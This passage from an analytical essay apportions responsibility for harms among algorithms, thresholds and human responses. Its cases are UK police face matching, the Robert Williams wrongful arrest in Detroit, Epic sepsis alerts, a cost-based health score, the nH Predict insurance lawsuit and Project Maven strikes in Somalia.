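An even split would have sent 500 of the 1,000 patrols to North over ten months. The milder rule would have sent 600, and the actual rule sent all 1,000. Given the biased records, choosing the actual rule over the milder one added 400 of the 500 extra patrols. Correcting the records alone would not have reliably prevented the imbalance, because with 50 crimes recorded in each district, one more in either would have sent every patrol there. Whoever chose the rule is therefore a cause of the extra patrols, however the inquiry treats the records.

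### Unequal errors in British face searches

In October 2024, British police chiefs reversed an increase in the face-matching threshold that they had made a month earlier to reduce bias. Wilding and Boffey quote police documents that describe "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" under the higher threshold. Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives among women than men, and differences between racial groups.

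The person at risk from a false match is someone in the database who looks like the suspect. The National Physical Laboratory ran searches for people who were not in its test database, and the gap in false match rates between Black and white people changed with the threshold.

| Threshold | People in the database correctly found | False matches, Black people | False matches, white people | Gap in percentage points |
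|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.6 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 5.5 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 21.3 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 39.4 |

As the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the gap between the two groups' false match rates grows sevenfold in percentage points, but the ratio between them falls from well over 100 to about 4, so defenders of a low threshold could cite the ratio and critics could cite the gap. The gap is the better guide to harm because it measures how many more false matches Black people face.

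The Home Office and the police chiefs refuse to say which threshold the police use. But the Home Office says that at that threshold the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where false matches were common for some groups.

Shapley values can divide the racial gap in false matches between the algorithm and the reversal. This calculation assumes that the higher threshold was 0.85 and the lower one 0.80. The reference case is a replacement algorithm with no racial gap, used at the higher threshold. Per 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database, the existing algorithm produces 60 more false matches for Black people than for white people at 0.85, and 546 more at 0.80. Replacing the algorithm would remove the whole gap of 546, while keeping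 the higher threshold would remove 486, or 89%. The Shapley values are 303 (55%) for the algorithm and 243 (45%) for the reversal. If the higher threshold was 0.90, at which there were no false matches, the split is equal.

These shares depend on whether the chiefs could have had a better algorithm in October 2024. If they couldn't, the 486 extra false matches are due entirely to the reversal. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* suggests that better software existed. Between a 2018 update and a version submitted for testing in 2024, Cognitec cut the false match rate for its worst-affected group, West African women of 65 and over, from 1.9% to 0.5%. Those rates come from a different test, so we can't add them to the table, but they suggest that some of the algorithm's share is the result of not upgrading. The Home Affairs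 Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) notes that attempts to modernise the national database were abandoned because of problems with time, cost and quality. On this evidence, much of the unequal error comes from two policy choices by different organisations, one about which software to buy and the other about how to set it.

Replacing the algorithm won't remove the second choice, which is where to set the threshold. The Home Office says the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation", a claim that depends on the threshold as well as the algorithm. It also says, in its summary of the tests, that the findings will inform the operational settings.

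### What did the higher threshold cost?

The chiefs' strongest argument is that the higher threshold lost real leads. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 reduced the share of people correctly found by only 1.6 percentage points, but in practice the share of searches with a possible match fell from 56% to 14%.

Two very different explanations fit that fall. The first is that the higher threshold produced no false matches and found 92% of the people who were in the database, as it did in the laboratory at 0.90. In that case, only about 15% of searches were for people in the database. Out of every 100 searches at the lower threshold, 56 returned something, but about 41 of those would have returned only false matches, so the police would have lost very little by raising the threshold.

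But images from security cameras are often much worse than laboratory images. If the higher threshold found only 30% of the people who were in the database, then about 47% of searches were for people in the database. If the lower threshold found nearly all of those people, only about 10 of the 56 searches with a result returned only wrong people, and raising the threshold lost the police many real leads. The police could check which explanation is closer by counting how many possible matches at the lower threshold were the right person. Without that count, a fall in "leads" is weak evidence for a lower threshold.

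Bias can also come from whom the police search for, because most false matches belong to the same ethnic group and sex as the person in the picture. The laboratory calculated that, at a threshold of 0.70, Black people would make up 20% of the top false matches if the people searched for reflected the population of England and Wales, which is about 4% Black. They would make up 25% if searches reflected arrests instead. An algorithm with equal error rates across groups would still produce more false matches for groups that the police search for more often.

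The laboratory also found that without a threshold, Black people would make up only 10% of the top false matches in the first of these scenarios. But without a threshold, every search returns somebody, while at a threshold of 0.70, only 15% of searches for people who aren't in the database do. Black people would therefore be the top false match in about 3% of such searches with the threshold and 10% without it. The threshold makes the remaining errors less equal across groups, but it reduces false matches in every group.

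### The police case that a match is only a lead

The Home Office treats search results as intelligence, not evidence, so officers must look for other evidence as well as making the two visual checks. If they always do both, a false match takes some of their time but rarely harms anybody, and a low threshold is a reasonable way to avoid missing a dangerous suspect. If the checks are what protects people, most of the responsibility for a wrongful arrest also shifts to whoever failed to carry them out.

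By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to police documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. Nobody knows how many people police had questioned after a false match. That December, the APCC (2025), which represents elected police and crime commissioners, called the lack of known harm to individuals "more by luck than design".

According to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, the government asked the police inspectorate to examine several questions, including whether the bias had affected people. The inspectorate reported in November 2026. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face comparison software, says police made 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That left about 216,000 sets of results for people to check.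 The inspectors found that officers had sometimes relied too heavily on possible matches without enough checks. Police did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect without a record of why.

The missing records weaken the evidence that there have been no wrongful arrests. If police don't record the search in the file, reviewers can't later connect the arrest with a false match. The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. If the software matches one of those photographs, the failure to delete it is a but-for cause of the match, even if the algorithm and threshold are ordinary.

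The number of searches is also partly a policy choice. POST, Parliament's science office, counted 252,798 searches of stored images in 2024, and the figure for the year to March 2026 is about 15% higher. At the same threshold, more searches produce more false matches. They also leave less time for each check unless the police add staff.

Live cameras leave less time for checks because officers have to decide while the person is still nearby. POST reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts (99.5%) from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were correct, at a threshold of 0.6. Scores from different algorithms aren't comparable, so the lower number doesn't mean a laxer setting than the national database's 0.8. What happens to someone the system wrongly flags still depends on the officer. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist who sued the force after its cameras misidentified him,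 says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. A count of wrongful arrests would omit his case because officers didn't arrest him.

Regulators have mostly responded with more rules for operators and managers. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office made 107 recommendations after auditing five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part. In November 2026, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* announced plans for specific legal powers and duties and an independent body to enforce standards. That body could require police to publish their thresholds and the results of their checks, which would make the missing calculation about lost leads possible.

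### One arrest in Detroit

In October 2018 somebody stole five watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a still from the security video through face-matching software, which picked out an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man from a nearby suburb. Kashmir Hill's *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020), in the New York Times, reports that the document sent to Detroit's detectives warned in capital letters that the match was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest.

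The software's output was correctly labelled. A detective then put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who worked for the shop. The contractor, who had seen only the video of the theft, chose Williams. The police used that identification to obtain a warrant. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams at home in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. He held the still from the video next to his face to show that he was not the man in it. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

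| Step | What happened | What would probably have prevented the arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The software matched a poor image to the wrong man | A better algorithm, or rejecting the image as too poor |
| Line-up | The contractor compared photographs with the same video | Requiring other evidence before a line-up |
| Warrant | The police had no independent evidence | A request for some before approval |
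| Arrest | Officers acted without finding out where Williams had been | A check on his whereabouts |

Each of these changes would probably have prevented the arrest, so each step was a but-for cause and has a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. Hill reports that a detective concluded during the interview that the computer must have got it wrong. The detective was right, but the computer's error explains only the first row.

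The later steps also differ in how much effort it would have taken to be careful. Williams eventually found a video he had posted from his car on the way home from work at about the time of the theft. Asking him where he had been would have taken a few minutes. By the measure of blame that takes effort into account, failing to ask deserves more blame than failing to build a better algorithm.

The line-up was hardly an independent check on the software's match. An innocent person the software picks from a huge collection of photographs will probably also look like the suspect to a human, especially one comparing the photograph with the same video.

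Some invented probabilities show how much this matters. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said in 2020 that the software used alone would misidentify people about 96% of the time, so suppose that 4% of matches are right. Suppose also that a witness picks out the real thief 70% of the time, and picks out an innocent suspect 10% of the time if that suspect has no special resemblance to the thief. Being picked then raises the probability that the suspect is the thief from 4% to

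(0.04 × 0.70) / (0.04 × 0.70 + 0.96 × 0.10) ≈ 23%.

But if the software chose the suspect for looking like the thief, the witness might pick out an innocent suspect 60% of the time. The probability that the suspect is the thief then rises only to about 5%, so the line-up has added almost nothing. There is no good reason to arrest anyone in either case.

In September 2019, before the arrest, Detroit began limiting face searches to violent crimes and home invasions, which would have ruled out a search over stolen watches. But the police had run their search months before the change, and nothing in the new policy stopped officers from acting on its result.

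In 2024 the city settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 and accepted further rules. Police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. To hold a line-up after a match, they need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. Officers must also have training in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour. These rules would have stopped the case against Williams at the step in the table's second row. They don't require a better algorithm or a higher threshold, so innocent people will still appear in search results, but witnesses should see fewer of them in line-ups.

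Some critics doubt that rules for officers are enough. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, repeats the Electronic Frontier Foundation's view that face recognition is too dangerous in police hands whether or not it is accurate. Williams's case gives that view some support, since officers disregarded a clear written warning. But the settlement's rules are harder to disregard than that warning, because a court can enforce them for four years. The settlement also requires an audit of every case since 2017 in which Detroit's police used face matching to obtain an arrest warrant. The audit could show how often officers had other evidence before they asked for a warrant.

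## In medical triage, is the fault in the score, the cut-off or the response?

Detroit's settlement left the face-matching software and its threshold alone and changed what officers may do with a match. A hospital whose warning system fails can also change how staff respond, or it can replace the model or move the cut-off. The best-studied of these warning systems are for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because early treatment improves a patient's chances and the first signs are easy to miss.

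Epic Systems, which makes the electronic records system that many US hospitals use, released a sepsis model in 2018. It scores each patient every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays in the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, using a cut-off of 6.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
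|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases although it produced alerts in 18% of all stays. Its precision was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The chance that it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without (its AUC) was 0.63, not far above the 0.50 expected from random ranking.

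Epic blamed the cut-off. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had picked a low cut-off that would suit a rapid response team wanting to check many patients, while a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. Epic added that each health system has to set its own cut-offs, balancing misses against false alerts. But the researchers' cut-off of 6 was within the range Epic recommended, and a higher one could only have added to the 1,709 misses.

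### What another cut-off would have done

We can estimate the trade-off from the AUC by assuming that the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.63. This simple model predicts that a cut-off with Michigan's false-positive rate would catch 31% of cases, close to the 33% the researchers observed, so it should be a fair guide to other cut-offs. Only the table's middle row contains observed figures.

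| Cut-off | Sepsis cases caught | False alerts | Share of stays with an alert | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | about 450 (17%) | about 2,900 | 9% | 13% |
| 6, as tested | 843 (33%) | 6,128 | 18% | 12% |
| Lower | about 1,530 (60%) | about 14,900 | 43% | 9% |

With this model, no cut-off would have given Michigan's staff a list that was both short and reasonably complete. Raising the cut-off would have halved the alerts and nearly halved the number of cases caught, with hardly any gain in precision. Lowering it would have added about 13 false alerts for each extra case caught. A false alert takes a few minutes and perhaps leads to some unneeded tests, while a missed case can be fatal. But the lower cut-off would have flagged 43% of patients, and no ward can treat that many as emergencies.

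A higher cut-off also delays the alert, because a patient's score takes time to climb. TechTarget reports that in a study of the same model at cut-offs of 8 to 10, clinicians had typically first acted on a suspected infection 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the cut-off.

Epic and Michigan disagree partly about what counts as sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. A patient whom the model "missed" under one definition may not have had sepsis under another. People therefore have to agree on which patients had sepsis before they can attribute the misses to the score, the cut-off or the response.

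### Alerts that follow the doctor

The original model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the score could rise because a doctor had noticed the problem. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist quoted in University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 53% when it used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

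A tool that flags patients whom doctors already suspect are ill can look accurate without helping anybody. Of the 843 sepsis patients whom the model flagged in Michigan, 660 received timely antibiotics anyway. The alerts could have made a difference for the other 183, or 7% of all sepsis patients. Epic cited those 183 as evidence in the model's favour, and the model would have provided a real benefit if staff had acted on the alerts. But staff would have had to respond to 6,971 alerts to help those patients, or 38 for each one.

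Likewise, when a model misses sepsis and the patient dies, the miss is a but-for cause of the death only if an alert would have come before the doctors recognised the illness and they would have acted on it.

### A better model and the same arithmetic

Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four US health systems and compared them using whatever cut-off caught 60% of sepsis cases at each.

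| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cut-off needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The original model ran silently at the same hospitals, which allows a direct comparison. At the cut-offs that caught 60% of cases, its precision was between 7% and 14%, while the revised model's was between 13% and 26%. The original model therefore needed about twice as many alerts to find the same number of patients. The revised model was better at every cut-off and every site, so the hospitals' choice of cut-off does not fully explain the original model's weakness.

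A hospital's choice of model is therefore now also a policy choice. Epic told the researchers that more than 100 organisations still used the original model in August 2025. If a patient at one of them dies after a missed alert, the hospital can't easily argue that no better model was available.

The second row of the table shows why a hospital can't copy another's cut-off. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic recommended a starting cut-off of 25 for evaluating the revised model. At Michigan, that would miss more than 40% of cases, because catching 60% requires a cut-off of 14. At Emory, it would catch more than 60% but produce more false alerts than the table shows. Epic is right that each hospital must choose its own cut-off, but a hospital can do so only after testing the model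 on its own patients.

The study left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic says the scores are unreliable at that point. This exclusion favours the model. These patients were 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, and counting them as misses lowers the share caught there from 60% to 42%. It would be harsh to criticise the software for these misses, since hardly any warning was possible, but a hospital estimating how many patients the tool can protect needs the lower figure.

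*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the revised model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts, with the scores hidden from everyone. At a cut-off of 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 19% of the other patients. The original model at Michigan had wrongly flagged a similar share, 17%, but caught only 33% of cases. Yet only 11% of the patients flagged in Massachusetts had sepsis, slightly less than in the Michigan test. Sepsis was rarer in Massachusetts, affecting 2.9% of patients compared with 6.6% in Michigan, and this cancelled out the improvement. A nurse judging the two models by how often an alert was right would not have noticed that the new one was better.

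The revised model also depends less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUC fell by at most 0.03 (from 0.85 to 0.82 in Oregon, for example). Dutta and colleagues found a larger fall, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they used only scores from before the first lactate test.

### When staff stop looking

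Alert fatigue is the tendency of staff to stop responding to alerts when most are false. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. If Michigan's staff had responded to correct and false alerts alike at that rate, the number of patients who might have benefited would have fallen from 183 to about 24.

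The usual figures understate how many false alerts staff see. Tuttle and colleagues tested the revised model, without local tuning, on 31,951 visits to three hospitals around Boston. When they counted each stay once, they found six false alerts for every true one. But staff see alerts as they arrive, and when the researchers checked each hour whether a high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one. At five minutes per check, a nurse would spend about two hours checking alerts for each correct one. A nurse who skips a check may help cause a death, but on the measure of blame that takes effort into account, much of the blame belongs to whoever decided to send nurses all these alerts.

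Fatigue can also worsen without any change in the settings. Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows* reports that the share of patients at 24 hospitals with an alert on a given day rose from 9% in the three weeks before their health systems' first COVID-19 cases to 21% in the three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35%, so staff had about 50% more patients with alerts to deal with. Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

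A common remedy is to mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the burden of alerts, though they note that it can't make the alerts more accurate. In an analysis by Tuttle and colleagues, muting alerts for eight hours reduced the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance, probably because patients who go on to develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early on. A nurse could dismiss a false alert at eight in the morning, and the system would then hide the correct alert at noon. The model would have detected the illness and the nurse would not have overlooked any correct alert on the screen, so the muting rule would be mainly responsible for the delay.

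### Do slow responses cost lives?

Clinicians responded much more often to a different sepsis tool, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that it produced 31,591 alerts at five hospitals over two years. Clinicians evaluated 89% of them, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. At their suggestion, the version described in that article alerted them only after a sign of organ dysfunction, which probably made the alerts later but more credible. The high response rate suggests that alert fatigue results partly from design, although TREWS and the Epic model differ in too many ways to credit any one feature.

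Adams and colleagues (2022) studied patient outcomes after TREWS alerts. According to the summary in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. The summary attributes this difference to the quick response. A hospital's lawyers could use the same figure to argue that the software had worked and that slow clinicians had caused the deaths.

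The study doesn't establish that a faster response prevented deaths. It was a cohort study, so patients weren't randomly assigned to a fast or slow response, and those who got a fast one may have been easier to save. In an invented example, 500 of 900 patients with sepsis have obvious symptoms and 400 have ambiguous ones, perhaps because another serious illness hides the infection. However quickly clinicians respond, 10% of the first group and 20% of the second die. Clinicians quickly confirm 80% of the obvious cases but only 50% of the ambiguous ones.

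| | Obvious cases | Ambiguous cases | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 400 | 200 | 80 | 13.3% |
| Confirmed later or never | 100 | 200 | 50 | 16.7% |

The difference is 3.3 points, as in the real study, even though a faster response would not have saved any patient. Researchers can adjust for how ill patients were only as far as the records show it, and the records often leave out what made a case ambiguous. The comparison could instead understate the benefit of speed if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death.

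Quick treatment of sepsis very probably saves some lives. But even if speed accounted for the whole difference in the example, it would explain only 3.3 of the 16.7 points, so a quicker response would have saved one in five of the patients who died after a slow one. That is too few to show that any particular death was more likely than not due to the delay. A response may also be slow for reasons other than carelessness, such as too few nurses on the ward.

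A randomised trial avoids the problem. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies, of which only three looked beyond the accuracy of the alerts. One of the three, a trial in a Thai emergency department, randomly assigned groups of patients to machine-learning alerts or ordinary care. With the alerts, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without them.

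That result separates the tool's accuracy from its effect on clinicians. About 60% of patients would have had antibiotics within the hour anyway, so the alerts could have added at most 40 percentage points, however many cases they detected. They added about 8, a fifth of what was possible. The other 32% of patients still waited longer than an hour, either because the model missed them or because staff didn't or couldn't respond in time. To tell how many delays were due to the model and how many to the staff response, a hospital would have to check how many of the patients who waited had triggered an alert.

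### A score that predicted cost

The sepsis models are at least designed to predict the illness that doctors want to treat. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial score that instead predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the following year. Health systems across the United States used it to find patients with complex needs for programmes that offered extra nursing and appointments.

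The score predicted cost almost equally well for Black and white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year because they received less of it. Poverty can make it hard to reach a doctor even with insurance, and some patients have reason to distrust the health system. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

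The hospital in the study used two cut-offs:

| Score | What happened |
|---|---|
| Above the 97th percentile | The system automatically identified the patient for enrolment |
| 55th to 97th percentile | The patient's doctor received background information and decided whether to recommend the programme |
| Below the 55th percentile | Nothing |

No cut-off would have removed the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fair selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black at every cut-off above the 50th percentile. At the 97th percentile, it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

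The second figure, the study's best-known result, came from a simulation that used patients' actual illnesses, which no developer could have known in advance, so it doesn't show what a different model would have achieved. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, one that predicted cost selected a group that was 14.1% Black, and one that predicted chronic illness selected a group that was 26.7% Black. An inquiry into the developer's choice of target should use this comparison, in which changing the target still nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The group selected by the chronic illness model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's group, but that difference matters only if the programme aims to find expensive patients.

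The lower cut-off gave doctors a chance to correct the score, because they could see patients' records and pick out those who were sicker than their scores indicated. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each score level, at the same rates as the doctors did, would have given 18.3%. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic illness at each level would have given 26.9%. On these figures, doctors made about a tenth of the possible correction, and even that could be due to chance.

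The doctors should not be blamed for the remaining nine tenths. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as those about nursing home residents, and the simulations could not include all of them. Nobody had told the doctors that the score was lower for Black patients than for white patients with the same illnesses, so they had little reason to look for the error. Allegheny County's call screeners corrected more of their tool's racial gap, but they had heard an allegation that was not used to calculate the score. The doctors also could not correct scores below the 55th percentile, because the system never sent them those patients.

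The main cause was therefore the choice to predict cost, which the developer made and the hospital accepted. Obermeyer and colleagues call it reasonable in some respects. The programme was partly meant to save money, and an actuarial review of the ten most widely used algorithms had judged them all by how well they predicted costs. Common practice makes the developer's choice easier to excuse, but doesn't change its effect. The hospital could have found the problem in its own records, as the researchers did, by checking whether patients with equal scores were equally ill.

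The amount of harm the choice caused is less certain, because the study measures who missed a place but not what happened to them afterwards. It also relies on the health systems' assumption that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme.

### An estimate that became a limit

A sound prediction of the right outcome can still cause harm if an organisation makes its staff treat it as a limit. That is the allegation about nH Predict, a nursing-home tool made by naviHealth, which belongs to the insurer UnitedHealth. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) describes the case of Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff in a class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken, aged 91, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. The insurer stopped paying for rehabilitation after about 19 days, and the family paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died.

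The most quoted claim in the case is that the tool has a 90% error rate, which is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed. But according to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of every 100,000 denials, that is 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody has reviewed the other 99,800. In this extreme case of the selective labels problem, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unreviewed denials were correct, to 99.98%, if none were.

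People who appeal, like the Australians who asked for reviews, are not a random sample. They may have the strongest cases, which would make the true error rate lower than 90%. But the frailest patients may be the least able to appeal, and some of them may have had equally strong cases. Reversals are also common across private Medicare insurers. Potter reports that these insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. A high reversal rate is therefore good evidence that something is wrong with how insurers deny care, but poor evidence about nH Predict in particular. Independent doctors could estimate the real error rate by reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen denials, including ones that nobody appealed.

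Even that review would not show whether the fault lay in the prediction or in how staff were required to use it. In 2023, naviHealth reportedly allowed its staff a 1% margin, which is about five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. If 20 days is the median for similar patients, half of them will need longer, however good the model is. Holding every stay to the prediction would then cut care short for many of that half. A more accurate model would reduce this harm but not end it. If the target applied to the average across many patients, case managers had more freedom, but they could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's.

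UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota left that question for later in the case (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The surviving claims, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, depend on whether the insurer kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. So the patients could win or lose regardless of how accurate the predictions were. Even a doctor's signature on each denial might not show that the insurer kept its promise, if the doctor had no real freedom to disagree.

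The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But the tool came with a contractor that had its own staff and targets, so this comparison can't isolate the tool's effect. Inpatient rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals may offer a better comparison, because UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for them. If denials there rose just as sharply, the company's policy would be a more likely cause than the algorithm. The court did not order the company to hand over its policies for those facilities, because the patients had offered no evidence that the policies were relevant.

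The case was still at the pre-trial stage in the second half of 2026. In May, an *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) postponed the deadlines for exchanging evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. In August, the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change prices filed with a regulator. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients' lawyers objected that the deadline for adding defences had passed more than a year before.

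The court-ordered evidence should reveal more about the rule than about the score. UnitedHealth must produce documents on how the tool works and what it was for, on its internal AI review board, and on the pay, evaluation and discipline of the staff who recommended how long care should last. It does not have to produce the tool's data, rules or source code. The lawsuit may therefore establish how much pressure staff were under to follow the predictions, but not how often the predictions were wrong.

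## In military targeting, can deaths be attributed to AI when the rules changed too?

The nursing-home lawsuit should at least reveal how closely UnitedHealth made its staff follow the predictions. Armed forces rarely disclose that much about their targeting software. They also tend to change the software, the rules and the number of strikes around the same time, which makes it hard to tell what effect any one change had.

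Project Maven is a US military programme that uses AI to find targets. Its early models used computer vision to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone video. Drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that the models reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia, in December 2017. US special forces stationed there were fighting al-Shabaab, an armed group allied with al-Qaeda.

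Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The data come from Airwars, a British group that records civilian deaths from military action. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the main figures, and the last row and column are calculated from these figures.

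| | Two years before | Two years after | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.39 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.16 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.32 |

Total deaths are the number of strikes multiplied by the deaths per strike, so the two increases multiply to give 3.16. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln 3.16 = ln 2.39 + ln 1.32, or 1.15 = 0.87 + 0.28.

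On this scale, more strikes account for about 76% of the rise and deadlier strikes for 24%. Shapley values give almost the same split, attributing 40 of the 54 extra deaths to the number of strikes and 14 to their deadliness.

Neither the number of strikes nor their deadliness can yet be attributed to AI or to any other cause. A tool that finds targets faster can increase the number of strikes even if all its detections are correct. A lower standard of proof can increase both the number and the deadliness, because the extra strikes are ones commanders would once have considered too doubtful.

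The 24% is also very uncertain. Roughly 9 of 64 strikes (14%) killed or injured civilians before Maven arrived, and roughly 31 of 153 (20%) did afterwards. The difference of 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

A single disputed incident could change the split. On 6 December 2017, the month Maven arrived, a truck carrying suspected al-Shabaab fighters exploded in the hamlet of Illimey and killed five civilians. In *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019), Amnesty International considers a US strike the most plausible cause, but US Africa Command (AFRICOM) said the incident matched none of its records. If Airwars counted these five deaths in the later period, moving them to the earlier one would cut the share associated with deadlier strikes from 24% to 6%. If it counted them in the earlier period, moving them to the later one would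 raise that share to 38%.

### The rules changed first

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Under the previous rules, the military needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Afterwards, according to Amnesty International, planners reportedly had to be only "reasonably certain" that a person belonged to an armed group. If, for illustration, near certainty means 95% and reasonable certainty means 80%, the military would have gone from treating a wrongful strike as 19 times as bad as a missed target to treating it as four times as bad.

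Approval also moved down the chain of command. Stars and Stripes reported that General Thomas Waldhauser, then the head of AFRICOM, could now approve offensive strikes without asking the president. Waldhauser had wanted this power because it would let the military attack targets "in a more rapid fashion". Maven's developers had the same aim, so we would expect either change to speed up the campaign.

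Senior officers disagreed about whether the standard of proof had changed. Serle (2017) reported that Waldhauser told journalists AFRICOM would still require near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. But Donald Bolduc, a retired general who commanded US special operations forces in Africa until June 2017, told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof "changed dramatically". Bolduc said the military now considered any man of fighting age a legitimate target if he was with suspected al-Shabaab members in an area it classed as supportive of the group. AFRICOM disputed this description but would not give its own. If Bolduc is right, perfect computer vision would not have protected a farmer who stopped to talk to a fighter in such an area, because the rule made both men legitimate targets.

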